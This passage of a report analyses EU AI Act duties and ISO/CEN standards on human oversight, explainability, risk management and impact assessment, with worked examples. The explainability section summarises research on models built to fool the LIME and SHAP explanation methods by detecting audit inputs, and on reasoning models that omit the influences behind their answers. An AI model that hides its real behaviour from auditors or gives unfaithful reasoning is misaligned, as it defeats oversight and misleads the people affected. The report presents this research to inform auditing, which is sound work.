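have missed discrimination or decided correctly. A test can still include clear cases, such as two applications that differ only in the applicant's sex but receive different scores. Such cases show whether overseers catch obvious discrimination, but not whether they would judge a disputed case as a court would.

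### Awareness and performance in the law

Article 14 requires the provider to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will treat this as merely a duty to notify overseers of the bias. A provider could display a daily warning and consider its duty met, even if officials still approve nearly everything. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment also received a warning, though about discrimination rather than automation bias, and still followed the generic AI as often as the fair one.

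Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a provider has to assess whether its oversight measures work, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* reads the article more narrowly, as requiring that a human be able to override the system. Laux and Ruschemeier's reading fits the article's purpose better. But a breach can lead to a substantial fine, which a court might hesitate to base on a duty that the article's words "remain aware" do not clearly express.

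Even on the broader reading, a breach is difficult to prove. A single wrong approval could be an ordinary mistake, and recreating the situation in an experiment would be slow and expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could, for example, check time stamps to see how long each decision took. The cause may also lie with the deployer, who controls the workload and working environment, but Article 14's point on automation bias addresses only the provider. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that deployers should also have to make overseers aware of the bias, as part of the training and support that Article 26 requires.

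A standard can close part of this gap by requiring a test. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that harmonised standards should refer to the current state of research. They also suggest that testing each oversight arrangement could be the "gold standard", but doubt that standards bodies will want to prescribe it for every high-risk system. The European draft, prEN 18229-3, does have separate clauses on awareness of automation bias and on testing for it. In the contents list that DIN published, both clauses and the next one start on the same page, which leaves little room for a detailed test method.

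A duty to test oversight also does not ensure that the oversight works. If the standard sets no pass mark, a provider whose overseers catch 30% of faults could comply just by measuring that rate. A single pass mark would not suit both insulin pumps and recruitment software, but the standard could require providers to set one before the test, justify it by the possible harm, and report false alarms as well as faults caught. If providers did not have to report false alarms, they could pass by making overseers suspicious of everything. Laux and Ruschemeier warn that the focus on automation bias already encourages such designs, which harm the deployer and the people whose sound results get overridden.

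The test conditions should also appear in the instructions for use. If officials passed with ten minutes per family, the result is weak evidence of how they would perform at an authority that gives them five. The deployer would then have to provide the ten minutes or repeat the test.

Such a test would not cover all systems. Article 6(3) exempts some systems in otherwise high-risk areas if the provider judges that they pose no significant risk, for example because they only support a human assessment. As Laux and Ruschemeier point out, people can over-rely on these systems too, but Article 14 does not apply to them.

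Data protection law gives deployers a separate reason to test. In its *SCHUFA* judgment on credit scoring, the EU's Court of Justice held that a decision can count as automated if an automated result is decisive, even when a person formally makes the decision. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that an organisation can fulfil its oversight duties under the AI Act and still make automated decisions that the General Data Protection Regulation restricts. An authority could use test results to show that its officials actually make the decisions, though poor results would be evidence against it.

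In the meantime, buyers can demand a test themselves. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* predicts that if anything settles whether human oversight works before late 2027, it will be contracts. An authority could buy a system only if its own officials catch at least 21 of 22 agreed faults under normal working conditions and stay within a limit on false alarms.

Walter (2023) argues that if overseers fail such a test, nobody should rely on them to prevent harm. Green would go further and bar government agencies from using an algorithm unless they have evidence that the proposed oversight works. Article 14 does not allow a provider to respond to a failed test by removing the overseers, so the provider has to improve the software or the conditions of oversight and test again, or keep the system off the market.

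## Explainability and transparency

A loan officer who sees only the word "refuse" cannot easily tell whether an AI system's recommendation is sound. In late 2025, SC 42 published two documents on the further information people might be given about such systems. ISO/IEC TS 6254 covers explanations of a system's behaviour, and ISO/IEC 12792 covers facts an organisation can disclose about the system, such as its purpose, its performance and the origin of its training data.

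### What counts as an explanation

TS 6254 (ISO/IEC, 2025) defines explainability as a property that "enables a given human audience to comprehend the reasons for the system's behaviour". A system can therefore be explainable to its developers but not to the people it assesses. Some researchers call this property interpretability and give "explainability" another meaning, but TS 6254 uses "explainability" for both.

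A reason can be a rationale, meaning information that affected the system's decision. It can also be a justification, meaning information sufficient to reach the same decision, whether or not the system used it. Suppose a bank's model refuses an applicant mainly because of her postal district. She also pays €900 a month on existing debts, and the bank's lending policy allows staff to refuse anyone who pays more than €800. "Your debt payments exceed €800" is a justification, and therefore counts as an explanation under TS 6254, even though the model never applied that policy.

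ISO/IEC also accept that an explanation for a refused loan applicant can focus on factors she understands and can control, even if this makes it less faithful to the system's inner workings. This is reasonable if she wants advice on her next application, but she needs the reasons for the decision if she wants to challenge it.

TS 6254 uses the term "behavioural accuracy" for how well an explanation predicts a system's decisions. Suppose a bank tells customers that its model refuses anyone who pays more than €800 a month on debts. Of 1,000 past applications, the model approved 800 and refused 200. The €800 rule gives the same result for 760 of the approvals and 120 of the refusals, so it matches the model in 88% of cases. But it is wrong for 80 of the 200 refused applicants, and refused applicants are the most likely to ask for an explanation. A rule that approved everyone would match the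 model in 80% of cases without explaining any refusals.

### Matching methods to people

The right explanation depends on what its recipient wants to do. Developers want to find and fix faults, so they need details of the system's inner workings, which most other people would not understand. Users want to know how far to rely on the system, and often have to justify their own actions to others. ISO/IEC give the example of a judge with software that scores the risk of releasing a defendant on bail. Before using the software, the judge needs a global explanation of how it generally works. In a particular case, the judge wants to know how reliable the score is, so a local explanation of that one prediction is more useful.

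TS 6254 groups methods by technique. The table adds when each is typically useful, though some methods fit more than one stage.

| Group in TS 6254 | Typical stage | Example for a lending model |
|---|---|---|
| Data explanation | Before training | Show how few young applicants the data contain |
| Inherently interpretable components | Design and training | Use a scorecard whose points anyone can add up |
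| Architecture- and task-driven methods | Design and training | Build a model that outputs reasons with each score |
| Local post hoc methods | After training | Show what lowered one applicant's score |
| Global post hoc methods | After training | Rank the inputs by their effect on all scores |
| Empirical analysis | Mostly after training | Remove an input and measure what changes |

Some explainability methods work with any model because they only compare inputs with outputs, while others work only with neural networks and need the network's internal values. For this reason, TS 6254 separates two meanings of "black box". A closed box gives outsiders only its outputs, while an opaque box has no intelligible structure even for someone with full access. A bank's simple scorecard behind a web interface is closed but not opaque, because an auditor could understand it if the bank gave them access.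 A language model with published weights is no longer closed, but it is still opaque, and publishing more files would not make it intelligible.

### One refused loan

Suppose the bank approves loans at a score of 600 or more, the average applicant scores 640, and the woman with the €900 debt payments scores 570. If the model simply adds up points, the contribution of each input is:

*contribution = points per unit × (applicant's value − average value)*

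The model deducts 0.1 points per euro of monthly debt payments, and the average applicant pays €550, so her payments contribute −0.1 × (900 − 550) = −35 points. With the other inputs, her score is:

*640 − 45 (postal district) − 35 (debt payments) − 15 (time in current job) + 25 (income) = 570*

| Recipient | Question | What the recipient gets | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | What would have to change? | "With monthly debt payments of €600 instead of €900, we would have approved your loan." | Local, contrastive |
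| Loan officer, as overseer | Is this score sound? | The four contributions, with the postal district at the top | Local, feature-based |
| Auditor | Does the model treat groups fairly? | Refusal rates by group, with and without the postal district as an input, and documentation of the data | Empirical analysis and global methods |

The applicant's explanation is true, since lowering her payments by €300 would add 30 points, but it omits the largest factor, her postal district. With the same finances and an average district, she would have scored 615 and received the loan. The officer can see this and question the refusal. The auditor can check whether the district affects some ethnic groups more than others, which an explanation of a single case cannot show.

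In more complex models, the effect of one input often depends on the others, so there is no single correct way to divide up the score. A common solution, the Shapley value, adds the inputs one at a time in every possible order and averages the change that each one causes. Four inputs have 24 possible orders, but ten have more than 3.6 million, so software usually estimates the result. The estimate can differ slightly between runs, so a later run may not match the explanation in a letter the bank has already sent the applicant.

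### Faithful and useful explanations

TS 6254 has an annex on limitations. In the draft ISO/IEC circulated in March 2025, the annex's headings include confirmation bias, over-interpretation, excessive persuasion, security and privacy, and information overload. Experiments support several of these concerns.

Post hoc explanation methods can miss what a model really does. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Slack, Hilgard and colleagues used several datasets, including one on German loan applicants, to build discriminatory models that two popular explanation methods made look harmless. Both methods feed a model artificial variations of a real case, and the models were built to detect these variations and give unbiased results for them. An auditor who suspects deliberate concealment therefore needs to test the model on real cases rather than rely on explanations alone.

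Language models can write their own explanations, but these may justify an answer rather than give the model's actual reasons for it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) added hints at an answer to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. The unfaithful reasoning tended to be longer than the faithful reasoning, so brevity does not explain the omissions.

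*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) reported much lower rates using a different test. Models were asked reversed pairs of questions, such as whether X is larger than Y and whether Y is larger than X. The test looked for models that systematically gave the same answer to both and supported each with a plausible argument. The rate was 13% for GPT-4o mini but only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning. This test could detect only reasoning that led to contradictions, whereas the hint test planted an influence on the answer and checked whether the model disclosed it. The hint test is closer to a bank's problem, because a model that used the postal district in every case without disclosing it might never contradict itself. Both studies used models that are now old, and a bank would have to test its own.

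Even a faithful explanation may not improve decisions. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu et al., 2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct, without making them better at recognising faults. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 106 experiments and found that explanations made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together. These are averages, and a particular explanation can still help with a particular task, so a provider that adds explanations to support oversight should test overseers with and without them.

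### Disclosing facts about a system

ISO/IEC 12792 is a taxonomy that sorts information about AI systems into four levels: context, system, model and dataset. For the lending software, the context level could cover effects on consumers and energy use, and the system level could cover the software's intended purpose and unsuitable uses. The model level includes the algorithm and the computing hardware, and the dataset level includes where the loan records came from and their known biases.

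The applicant could not learn from any of this why the bank refused her, and even a perfect explanation of her score would not show how often the model is wrong. TS 6254 therefore excludes transparency from its concept of explainability, so a provider that needs both has to use both documents.

The taxonomy is modular, so if the software contains another company's general-purpose model, the software's provider can refer to that company's documentation of the model and write its own account of the complete system. The provider can leave out the other company's list of recommended uses if they are irrelevant to lending. This saves work, but the provider depends on documentation that it may be unable to check.

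ISO/IEC 12792 does not require an organisation to disclose everything in the taxonomy. CEN-CENELEC's *EN ISO/IEC 12792:2025* (2025) explains that some elements do not exist for every system, and others may be confidential or private, such as source code or what individual data labellers earned. An organisation can also weigh the costs and benefits of each disclosure. This flexibility is necessary in a standard for every kind of AI, but it means that one bank could use the taxonomy and publish forty pages while another used it and published two pages.

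The definitions of transparency also differ slightly. ISO/IEC 22989 refers to appropriate information being "made available" to stakeholders, whereas TS 6254 uses "communicated". A bank that posts a document on its website has made it available, but has arguably not communicated it to an applicant who does not know that the bank uses AI.

### Article 13 and the deployer

Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires providers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Systems that assess people's creditworthiness are generally high-risk, so the provider of a bank's lending software must give the bank instructions for use that address the subjects listed in the article. ISO/IEC 12792 covers most of these subjects.

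| Information under Article 13(3) | Closest part of ISO/IEC 12792 | How well they match |
|---|---|---|
| Intended purpose | Intended purposes (8.4.2) | Closely |
| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Quality and performance (8.7) | Partly; no separate heading for cybersecurity |
| Foreseeable misuse and its risks | Precluded uses (8.4.6), risk management (8.3.4) | Partly |
| Technical ability to explain outputs, where applicable | Access to internal elements (8.6) | Weakly; TS 6254 covers the methods |
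| Performance for particular groups, when appropriate | Functional correctness (9.6), data biases (10.6) | Partly |
| Training, validation and test data, when appropriate | Data used (9.5), datasets (10) | Closely |
| Human oversight measures | Human factors (8.5.7) | Partly |
| Mechanisms for collecting and reading logs, where relevant | Logging and storing (8.5.4) | Closely |

The taxonomy also covers topics that Article 13 does not, such as labour practices and the environment. Article 13 differs mainly in making its list a legal duty, although several items apply only "where applicable" or "when appropriate". A provider cannot omit the intended purpose on the grounds that the burden of disclosing it outweighs the benefit.

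### Article 86 and the applicant

Article 86 gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies to decisions based on the output of high-risk systems for listed uses, except those for critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

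The duty falls on the deployer, here the bank, although the provider designed the model. Article 13 requires the provider to describe the system's ability to explain outputs only "where applicable", so a bank could buy software that gives it little help in complying with Article 86. The bank should therefore make the necessary explanations a condition of the contract.

Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide such a right, and for loans it often does. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case about a woman who was refused a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check, the EU's Court of Justice held that the General Data Protection Regulation entitles people to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Providing a complex formula is not enough, but showing how different data would have changed the result may be. EU consumer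 credit rules that apply from 20 November 2026 also give borrowers a right to an explanation of automated credit assessments.

The words "actually applied" point to a rationale. A bank that told the applicant only about its €800 policy would be giving an explanation under TS 6254, but probably not the one the Court requires. The sentence about reducing her payments to €600 is closer, because it describes the model's real behaviour. Relying on it alone would still be risky, since the bank chose the one change that does not reveal the postal district.

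### What the provider has to decide alone

Neither standard sets a threshold for a sufficient explanation. TS 6254 offers guidance. Its introduction presents the methods as ways to comply with regulation, but using one of them is not enough to show compliance. *In Terms of Explainability* (2026) refers to a proposal for a definition with adjustable parameters, which could help make aspects of explainability measurable. Until a standard adopts a similar definition, the provider of the lending software has to decide how many factors to show, how accurate a simplified explanation must be, and what to do when repeated estimates disagree.

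The provider also has to choose whom to compare the applicant with. Compared with the average applicant, she loses 45 points because of her postal district, but compared with others from the same district she loses none, and her debt payments become the main reason for her score. Both calculations are correct, but the second would hide the effect of the postal district, which is what an auditor is looking for. A provider should therefore choose the comparison before seeing the results and record why.

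### The European draft on transparency

According to its *General FAQ*, the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for a standard on transparency and information for users. *Explainability in AI Policies* (2023) noted that they can meet such requests by adopting ISO/IEC standards or writing their own. For transparency they have done both. They adopted ISO/IEC 12792 without changes in 2025, but adoption alone creates no presumption of conformity, and the standard would be a weak basis for one because it is a taxonomy that sets no minimum disclosures.

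Explainability and transparency now have their own draft, prEN 18229-2, one of the parts into which JTC 21 split its original joint draft. In March 2026, ISS's *prSRPS EN 18229-3:2026* (2026) still listed transparency together with human oversight as Part 3. By July, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026) listed transparency separately as Part 2, with logging as Part 1. Older documents may use the number prEN 18229-2 for a project on accuracy and robustness, which DIN had previously registered under that number.

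According to its scope, prEN 18229-2 contains requirements as well as guidance, like the draft on human oversight, so it could set the minimum contents that ISO/IEC 12792 does not specify. The scope mentions transparency but not explainability, so prEN 18229-2 may not specify how faithful an explanation has to be.

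## Risk management

The number of faults an overseer may miss and the amount a bank should disclose about its model depend on how much harm the system could do. Organisations assess this harm through risk management, a repeated process of finding out what could go wrong, judging how serious it is and deciding what to do about it. ISO/IEC 23894 gives guidance on this process for AI, and Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires it of providers of high-risk systems. The standard and the Act define risk differently, so a company can follow the guidance carefully and still overlook what the Act protects.

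### ISO 31000 applied to AI

ISO 31000 is the general standard for risk management and suits any organisation and any kind of risk. ISO/IEC 23894, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance on risk management* (2023), extends ISO 31000 to AI. It keeps the older standard's clause structure and adds text only where AI needs it. For three of the eight principles of risk management it has "no specific guidance beyond ISO 31000:2018", and its clauses on implementation and evaluation only refer back to ISO 31000, so a company needs both standards.

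Both documents are guidance. CEN approved ISO/IEC 23894 without changes in February 2024 as EN ISO/IEC 23894. This approval made it a national standard across Europe but, as with ISO/IEC 12792, did not create a presumption of conformity.

Suppose a retail chain receives 10,000 job applications a year and builds software to filter them, so recruiters read only those that pass. The table shows this software at each stage of the cycle.

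| Step | What the organisation does | The retail chain |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Sets the scope and the criteria for judging risks | Lists its AI systems and decides to accept any risk with an expected loss below €50,000 a year |
| Identification | Looks for sources of risk, events and consequences | Notices that the software marks down gaps in employment, which are common among disabled applicants |
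| Analysis | Estimates likelihood and consequences | Expects a 2% chance per year of a discrimination claim costing €150,000 |
| Evaluation | Compares the result with the criteria | 0.02 × €150,000 = €3,000, far below the limit |
| Treatment | Avoids, reduces, shares or retains the risk | Retains it |
| Monitoring and review | Checks whether anything has changed | Looks again in a year |

Much of what ISO/IEC 23894 adds concerns the first step. It recommends an inventory of everywhere an organisation develops or uses AI. If an AI system replaces an older one, the organisation can compare the risks of the two, which is fairer than comparing the new system with a perfect one. The organisation should also consider whether staff will lose skills as AI takes over more of their judgement. The guidance warns that AI can affect more people than the organisation first expected, including people outside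 it.

The last step matters more for AI than for most technology because some systems keep learning and because customers' expectations and the law change quickly. A yearly review would be too slow for software that the chain retrains every month.

Organisations can identify risks by working from objectives and from sources of risk, as ANSI's *ISO/IEC 23894:2023* explains. Annex A lists common objectives, including fairness, privacy and safety. Scribd's *ISO/IEC 23894:2023 AI Risk Management*, a user's summary, names the seven sources in Annex B: complex environments, lack of transparency, the level of automation, machine learning, hardware, the system's life cycle and the readiness of the technology. For the hiring software, machine learning is the obvious source, since the model learned from the chain's past hires. The level of automation is another, because no recruiter reads the applications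 the software filters out. Hardware hardly matters here. The list helps a company find causes, but a single cause can hurt the company, the applicants or both, and the company still has to decide whose losses to count.

### Two definitions of risk

| | ISO 31000 | AI Act, Article 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | The "effect of uncertainty on objectives" | The combination of the probability of harm and its severity |
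| Can the effect be positive? | Yes | No |
| What counts | The organisation's objectives | Under Article 9, harm to health, safety or fundamental rights |
| Who decides what counts | The organisation | The legislature |

A note in 23894 acknowledges that standards define risk in "significantly different" ways and that this often causes confusion. The confusion can be expensive.

The retail chain has 4,000 qualified applicants a year, of whom 400 are disabled. The software filters out 30% of the qualified disabled applicants and 10% of the others, leaving 3,520 qualified people. If the chain has 500 jobs to fill, it can fill them all with suitable people and loses almost nothing. It therefore records the risk in its register at €3,000 a year and ranks it below a leaking warehouse roof.

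Under the Act's definition, the calculation starts with the applicants. The software filters out 120 disabled applicants a year, but would filter out only 40 if it treated them like other applicants. The remaining 80 lose the chance of a job because of a gap that their disability caused. The probability is high, and exclusion from work on a protected ground is severe. The Act also classes the software as high-risk, whatever the register shows, because recruitment is one of the uses the Act lists.

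The chain could correct its register by adding fines, as a competent risk manager would. A provider that breaches its obligations can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Even a 1% annual chance of a €15 million fine would add €150,000 a year to the risk and take it over the chain's limit. But the entry would then depend on how likely the chain is to be caught. The register would show a much lower risk in a country with an idle regulator than in one with an active regulator, even if the same number of applicants were excluded.

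The difference also affects which measures seem worthwhile.

| Measure | Expected loss to the chain | Risk to disabled applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Insure against discrimination claims | Falls | Unchanged |
| Tell rejected applicants less about the software | Falls, at least for a while | Unchanged |
| Stop scoring gaps in employment | Falls | Falls sharply |

Sharing a risk through insurance is a normal treatment under ISO 31000. It does nothing for the applicants, but a company that considered only its own losses might well prefer it to rebuilding the model.

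### Article 9 step by step

Article 9 applies to providers, and the retail chain is one because it built the software and uses it under its own name. The chain must set up and document a risk management system and maintain it throughout the software's life. The article describes this as a continuous process with four parts.

The first step is to identify and analyse the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights when recruiters use the software as intended. The next is to estimate and evaluate the risks of both intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. Any further risks that monitoring data reveal once the software is in use also have to be evaluated. The final step is to adopt measures against the risks.

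Misuse here means any use outside the intended purpose, malicious or not, that could result from foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. A store manager might use the applicant scores to decide which trainees to dismiss. Or the chain's calendar program might read the scores and cancel interviews automatically, although the designers meant a recruiter to decide. A provider that sells its software to others has to consider such uses in advance. Nannini and colleagues warn that this is hard for providers of general-purpose agents, who cannot predict what customers will do with them. They suggest that such providers either exclude sensitive uses, by contract and technical means, or design for the strictest rules that could foreseeably apply.

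The fourth part of paragraph 2 requires measures only against the risks identified in the first part, which covers intended use. Read alone, it would not require any measures against the risk of misuse, even after that risk had been evaluated. Paragraph 5 closes this small gap because it calls for reducing the risks identified and evaluated under all of paragraph 2.

Article 9(3) limits the duty to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. If a recruiter ignores the software and rejects disabled applicants out of prejudice, the employer has broken employment law, but Article 9 does not require the provider to address that risk through the software's design.

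#### The order of measures

Paragraph 5 sets an order for risk measures similar to that used by functional safety engineers for machines. The provider first eliminates or reduces risks through design, as far as technically feasible. It then adds controls for the risks it cannot eliminate, and gives deployers information and, where appropriate, training, taking into account what they can be expected to know.

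For the hiring software, the design measure is to remove employment gaps from the score. A possible control is to have recruiters reread applications just below the cut-off. Suppose that, in each group, rereading reinstates half of the qualified people whom the software filters out.

| Measures | Disabled applicants filtered out | Others filtered out | Extra exclusions among the 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
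| None | 30% | 10% | 80 |
| Rereading only | 15% | 5% | 40 |
| Gaps removed from the score | 14% | 10% | 16 |
| Both | 7% | 5% | 8 |

The chain could not justify relying on rereading alone when a feasible design change would reduce the problem further. Rereading needs no new model and would halve the problem, but it depends on recruiters staying attentive. A notice telling recruiters that the software disadvantages disabled people would be the weakest measure.

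#### Acceptable residual risk

Paragraph 5 requires that the risk remaining after the provider's measures "is judged to be acceptable", both for each hazard and for the system overall. The article does not set an acceptable level or specify who judges, so in practice the provider judges first and an authority may disagree later.

The overall judgement is necessary because small risks add up. Suppose the software also misreads scanned documents and undervalues foreign qualifications, and each of its three faults filters out 4% of the qualified applicants exposed to it. With a limit of 5% per hazard, all three pass. But if the faults are independent, an applicant exposed to all of them is filtered out with a probability of:

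*1 − (1 − 0.04)³ = 11.5%*

The provider must define metrics and probabilistic thresholds, then test the system against them before release. The chain could, for example, set a limit of two percentage points on the difference between the two groups' rates. With both measures in place, the software would narrowly pass.

Measures can also conflict. Asking every applicant about disabilities would make the test more accurate but create a privacy risk. Paragraph 4 requires the provider to consider such interactions. Paragraph 9 requires providers to consider whether the system is likely to harm minors or other vulnerable groups. Companies that already manage risk under other EU laws, such as makers of medical devices, may combine the two sets of procedures.

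### The draft European standard, prEN 18228

*Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (Lewis, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, 2025) names ISO/IEC 23894 as one of the international standards that match topics in the European Commission's request. JTC 21 adopted it, but instead of offering it as the standard for Article 9, then wrote a separate draft with requirements, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), known as prEN 18228.

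The draft defines risk by the probability and severity of harm, as the Act does. It builds on product safety and takes its definition of a risk management file from ISO 14971, the standard for medical devices. Damage to property or the environment counts as harm when it can affect people's health, safety or fundamental rights. The scope states that the document "is not intended for managing risk faced by organizations".

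| Article 9 | Clauses of prEN 18228 | What the draft's headings add |
|---|---|---|
| Documented, continuous process (paragraphs 1 and 2) | 4.1, 4.5, 4.6, 5 | A risk management plan and a file of records |
| Identifying and analysing risks (2(a)) | 6.2, 6.3 | Hazards, risk scenarios and hazardous situations |
| Foreseeable misuse (2(b)) | 6.2.2 | Its own step in the analysis |
| Data from use (2(c)) | 12 | Collecting and reviewing information, then acting on it |
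| Order of measures (5) | 9.1 | A "hierarchy of risk control" |
| Acceptable residual risk (5) | 4.4, 9.3, 10 | Criteria for single and overall risks |
| Testing (6 to 8) | 8 | A test plan, monitoring and reports |
| Minors and vulnerable groups (9) | None | No heading of its own |

An annex explains how hazard, risk scenario, hazardous situation and harm relate. For the retail chain, the hazard could be the link that the model has learned between employment gaps and poor work. In the risk scenario, someone returning from a long illness applies and gets a low score. The situation becomes hazardous because recruiters do not read low-scoring applications, and the harm is the lost interview. Separating these stages shows the retailer where it can intervene. It can remove the hazard by correcting the model, or intervene later by having recruiters read low-scoring applications.

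Providers must set objective criteria for acceptable risk, but the draft "does not specify acceptable risk levels". Two companies with similar hiring software could therefore set limits of two and six percentage points, and both might conform if they could justify their choices. An annex covers the evidence for such criteria. The draft also refers to the generally acknowledged state of the art, which need not include the latest research, so a provider would have to use accepted methods of testing for bias but not an experimental method published last month.

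Fundamental rights fit this scheme less well than injuries do. An engineer can compare a one-in-a-million risk of a burn with a one-in-a-thousand risk of a scratch. But if the retail chain records eight extra exclusions a year as acceptable, that record will not by itself protect it against a discrimination claim from one of the eight people. Rights also differ in legal strength. Lewis and colleagues point out that the EU's Court of Justice has let individuals rely directly on the Charter's right to non-discrimination, but has held that workers' right to information and consultation needs more specific legislation. The draft covers such differences, and the criteria for interfering with rights, in an informative annex, which offers guidance on the hardest part of the judgement but sets no requirements.

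#### The enquiry

The draft reached the enquiry stage on 7 May 2026, almost fifteen months after its due date, according to iTeh Standards' catalogue entry *AI Risk Management*. The Finnish standards body SFS (2026) took comments until 9 July. In Germany, the comment period ran from 11 September to 11 November, according to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026). CEN and CENELEC had apparently announced no result by early December. Nannini and colleagues report that the draft was already controversial before the enquiry, with more than 400 requests for reconsideration under review.

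The catalogue lists 30 March 2027 as the standard's forecast publication date. The rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment apply from 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026. The retail chain would therefore have about eight months to apply the standard. By October 2026, only the standard on quality management had been published, and the forecast date for this one could be pushed back again.

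CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) allows certain drafts to skip the formal vote after a positive enquiry, which may speed up publication. Comments are then held for the next version. Nannini and colleagues count six such drafts. If prEN 18228 is one of them, its first edition could contain known faults. One possible fault is that the draft's only normative reference is to the joint trustworthiness standard, which JTC 21 has since split up.

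### Is the gap conceptual?

A company may not be able to close the gap between ISO/IEC 23894 and Article 9 just by adding the missing topics, because the two may also differ in whose risks they address. Nannini and colleagues find such a difference, which they call a "conceptual departure in risk subject", between ISO/IEC 42001, the management system standard, and the European standard on quality management. ISO/IEC 42001 manages risk to the organisation, while the European standard manages risk to people outside it. Nannini and colleagues argue that an annex mapping one text to the other cannot bridge this difference unless it is addressed as a question of design. They do not apply the argument to 23894, but prEN 18228 excludes the risks that organisations face, which suggests that the same comparison can be made.

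The ISO definition of risk can cover harm to outsiders, because ISO 31000 leaves the objectives open and an organisation can make protecting outsiders one of them. If the retail chain's board resolves that no qualified applicant should lose an interview because of a disability, the 80 exclusions are a large deviation from an objective. The chain then has to rank them near the top of its risk register, even if they cost it nothing. The guidance in ISO/IEC 23894 encourages this. It lists fairness among the common objectives, recommends that organisations consider effects on human rights, and refers to risks "to the organization, individuals and societies".

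Under ISO/IEC 23894, the protection of job applicants can depend on a company's board. The board sets the company's appetite for risk, and stakeholders' expectations about fundamental rights are one factor in the company's internal context, listed under contractual relationships and commitments. Suppose a company's recruitment software counts employment gaps in applicants' scores and saves €400,000 a year in recruiters' time, and removing the gaps from the score would halve the saving. ISO 31000 counts positive effects as well as negative ones and allows an organisation to take a risk in pursuit of an opportunity, so the board could decide that the saving matters more than the risk to applicants. Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires the company to reduce that risk through design as far as is technically feasible, and does not mention lost savings.

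The gap is therefore conceptual, but it is more about who may set and trade off the objectives than about whose harm the word "risk" can cover. It is also narrower than Nannini and colleagues suggest, because prEN 18228 lets providers set their own criteria for acceptable risk. An international standard could close most of the gap by requiring that the objectives always include protecting health, safety and fundamental rights, and that gains to the organisation never offset harm to others. Current practice makes this unlikely. Lewis and colleagues note that ISO/IEC and CEN-CENELEC guidelines keep legal compliance out of standards, and that rights and ethics have mostly been covered in technical reports that contain no requirements.

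A company that already uses ISO 31000 can keep its risk register and add a second score for harm to people outside the company, based on an impact assessment. It can then treat a risk as serious if either score is high. The retail chain's entry would show "€3,000" in one column and "80 people a year" in the other, and a financial saving could not offset the harm to people.

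## Impact assessment

The purpose of an impact assessment is to work out which people outside an organisation an AI system affects, and how many. Without this information, a risk register cannot show harm to them. ISO/IEC 42005, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment* (2025), defines an impact assessment as a "formal, documented process" for considering a system's impacts on individuals, groups and societies. This definition requires only that impacts be considered, so an organisation can record a serious harm and still go ahead with the system.

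### When to assess, and who takes part

ISO recommends assessing a system throughout its life cycle, from design to monitoring after release. Each organisation sets its own timetable. According to the final draft that ISO/IEC circulated in January 2025, the timing can depend on the law, contracts, the system's risk level and what customers expect. An organisation can also use a shorter assessment to decide which systems need the full one. If it assesses only "high-risk" systems, it should document how it defines that term.

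A municipality that wants to buy software that flags benefit claims for fraud review would do best to start the impact assessment before it signs the contract, while dropping the project still costs little.

The municipality should consider repeating the assessment when the tool's intended use, users, data, performance or surroundings change, or when the law or the municipality's contracts change. The draft advises doing this before making the change, which is possible when the change is planned, such as extending the tool from housing benefit to child benefit. But a decline in the tool's performance can go unnoticed, so the municipality also needs a fixed date for review.

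Someone has to be responsible for the scope, the resources, the approval and contact with potential contributors. The draft's examples of contributors are lawyers, labour representatives, and staff from research and development, marketing and sales, security and operations. It allows for other interested parties but does not name the people the system assesses. A municipality could therefore follow the guidance fairly closely without speaking to any claimants.

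### A short assessment of the fraud tool

Clause 6 of the standard covers what to record. The table uses its headings, with invented figures for one year.

| Heading in ISO/IEC 42005 | The municipality's entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose and intended uses (6.3.3, 6.3.4) | Select claims for an officer to review |
| Unintended uses (6.3.5) | Refusing a claim because of the flag alone |
| Data information and quality (6.4) | Past claims, of which 1% were fraudulent; earlier investigators concentrated on people with irregular incomes |
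| Algorithm and model (6.5) | Flags 90% of fraudulent claims and 5% of honest ones |
| Deployment environment (6.6) | 100,000 claims a year; a review takes two hours, and payment stops until it is finished |
| Directly affected parties (6.7.2) | Claimants and their families |
| Other interested parties (6.7.3) | Benefit officers, advice centres, taxpayers |
| Benefits and harms (6.8.2) | 900 fraudulent claims found; 4,950 honest claimants investigated and left without money for a time |
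| Failures and foreseeable misuse (6.8.3) | Misread documents; officers who treat a flag as proof |
| Measures (6.9) | Continue payments during the review; flag fewer claims |

The entry on benefits and harms combines figures from three other headings. Of the 100,000 claims, 1,000 are fraudulent, and the tool flags 90% of them, or 900. It also flags 5% of the 99,000 honest claims, or 4,950. The share of flags that are right is therefore:

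*900 ÷ (900 + 4,950) = 15%*

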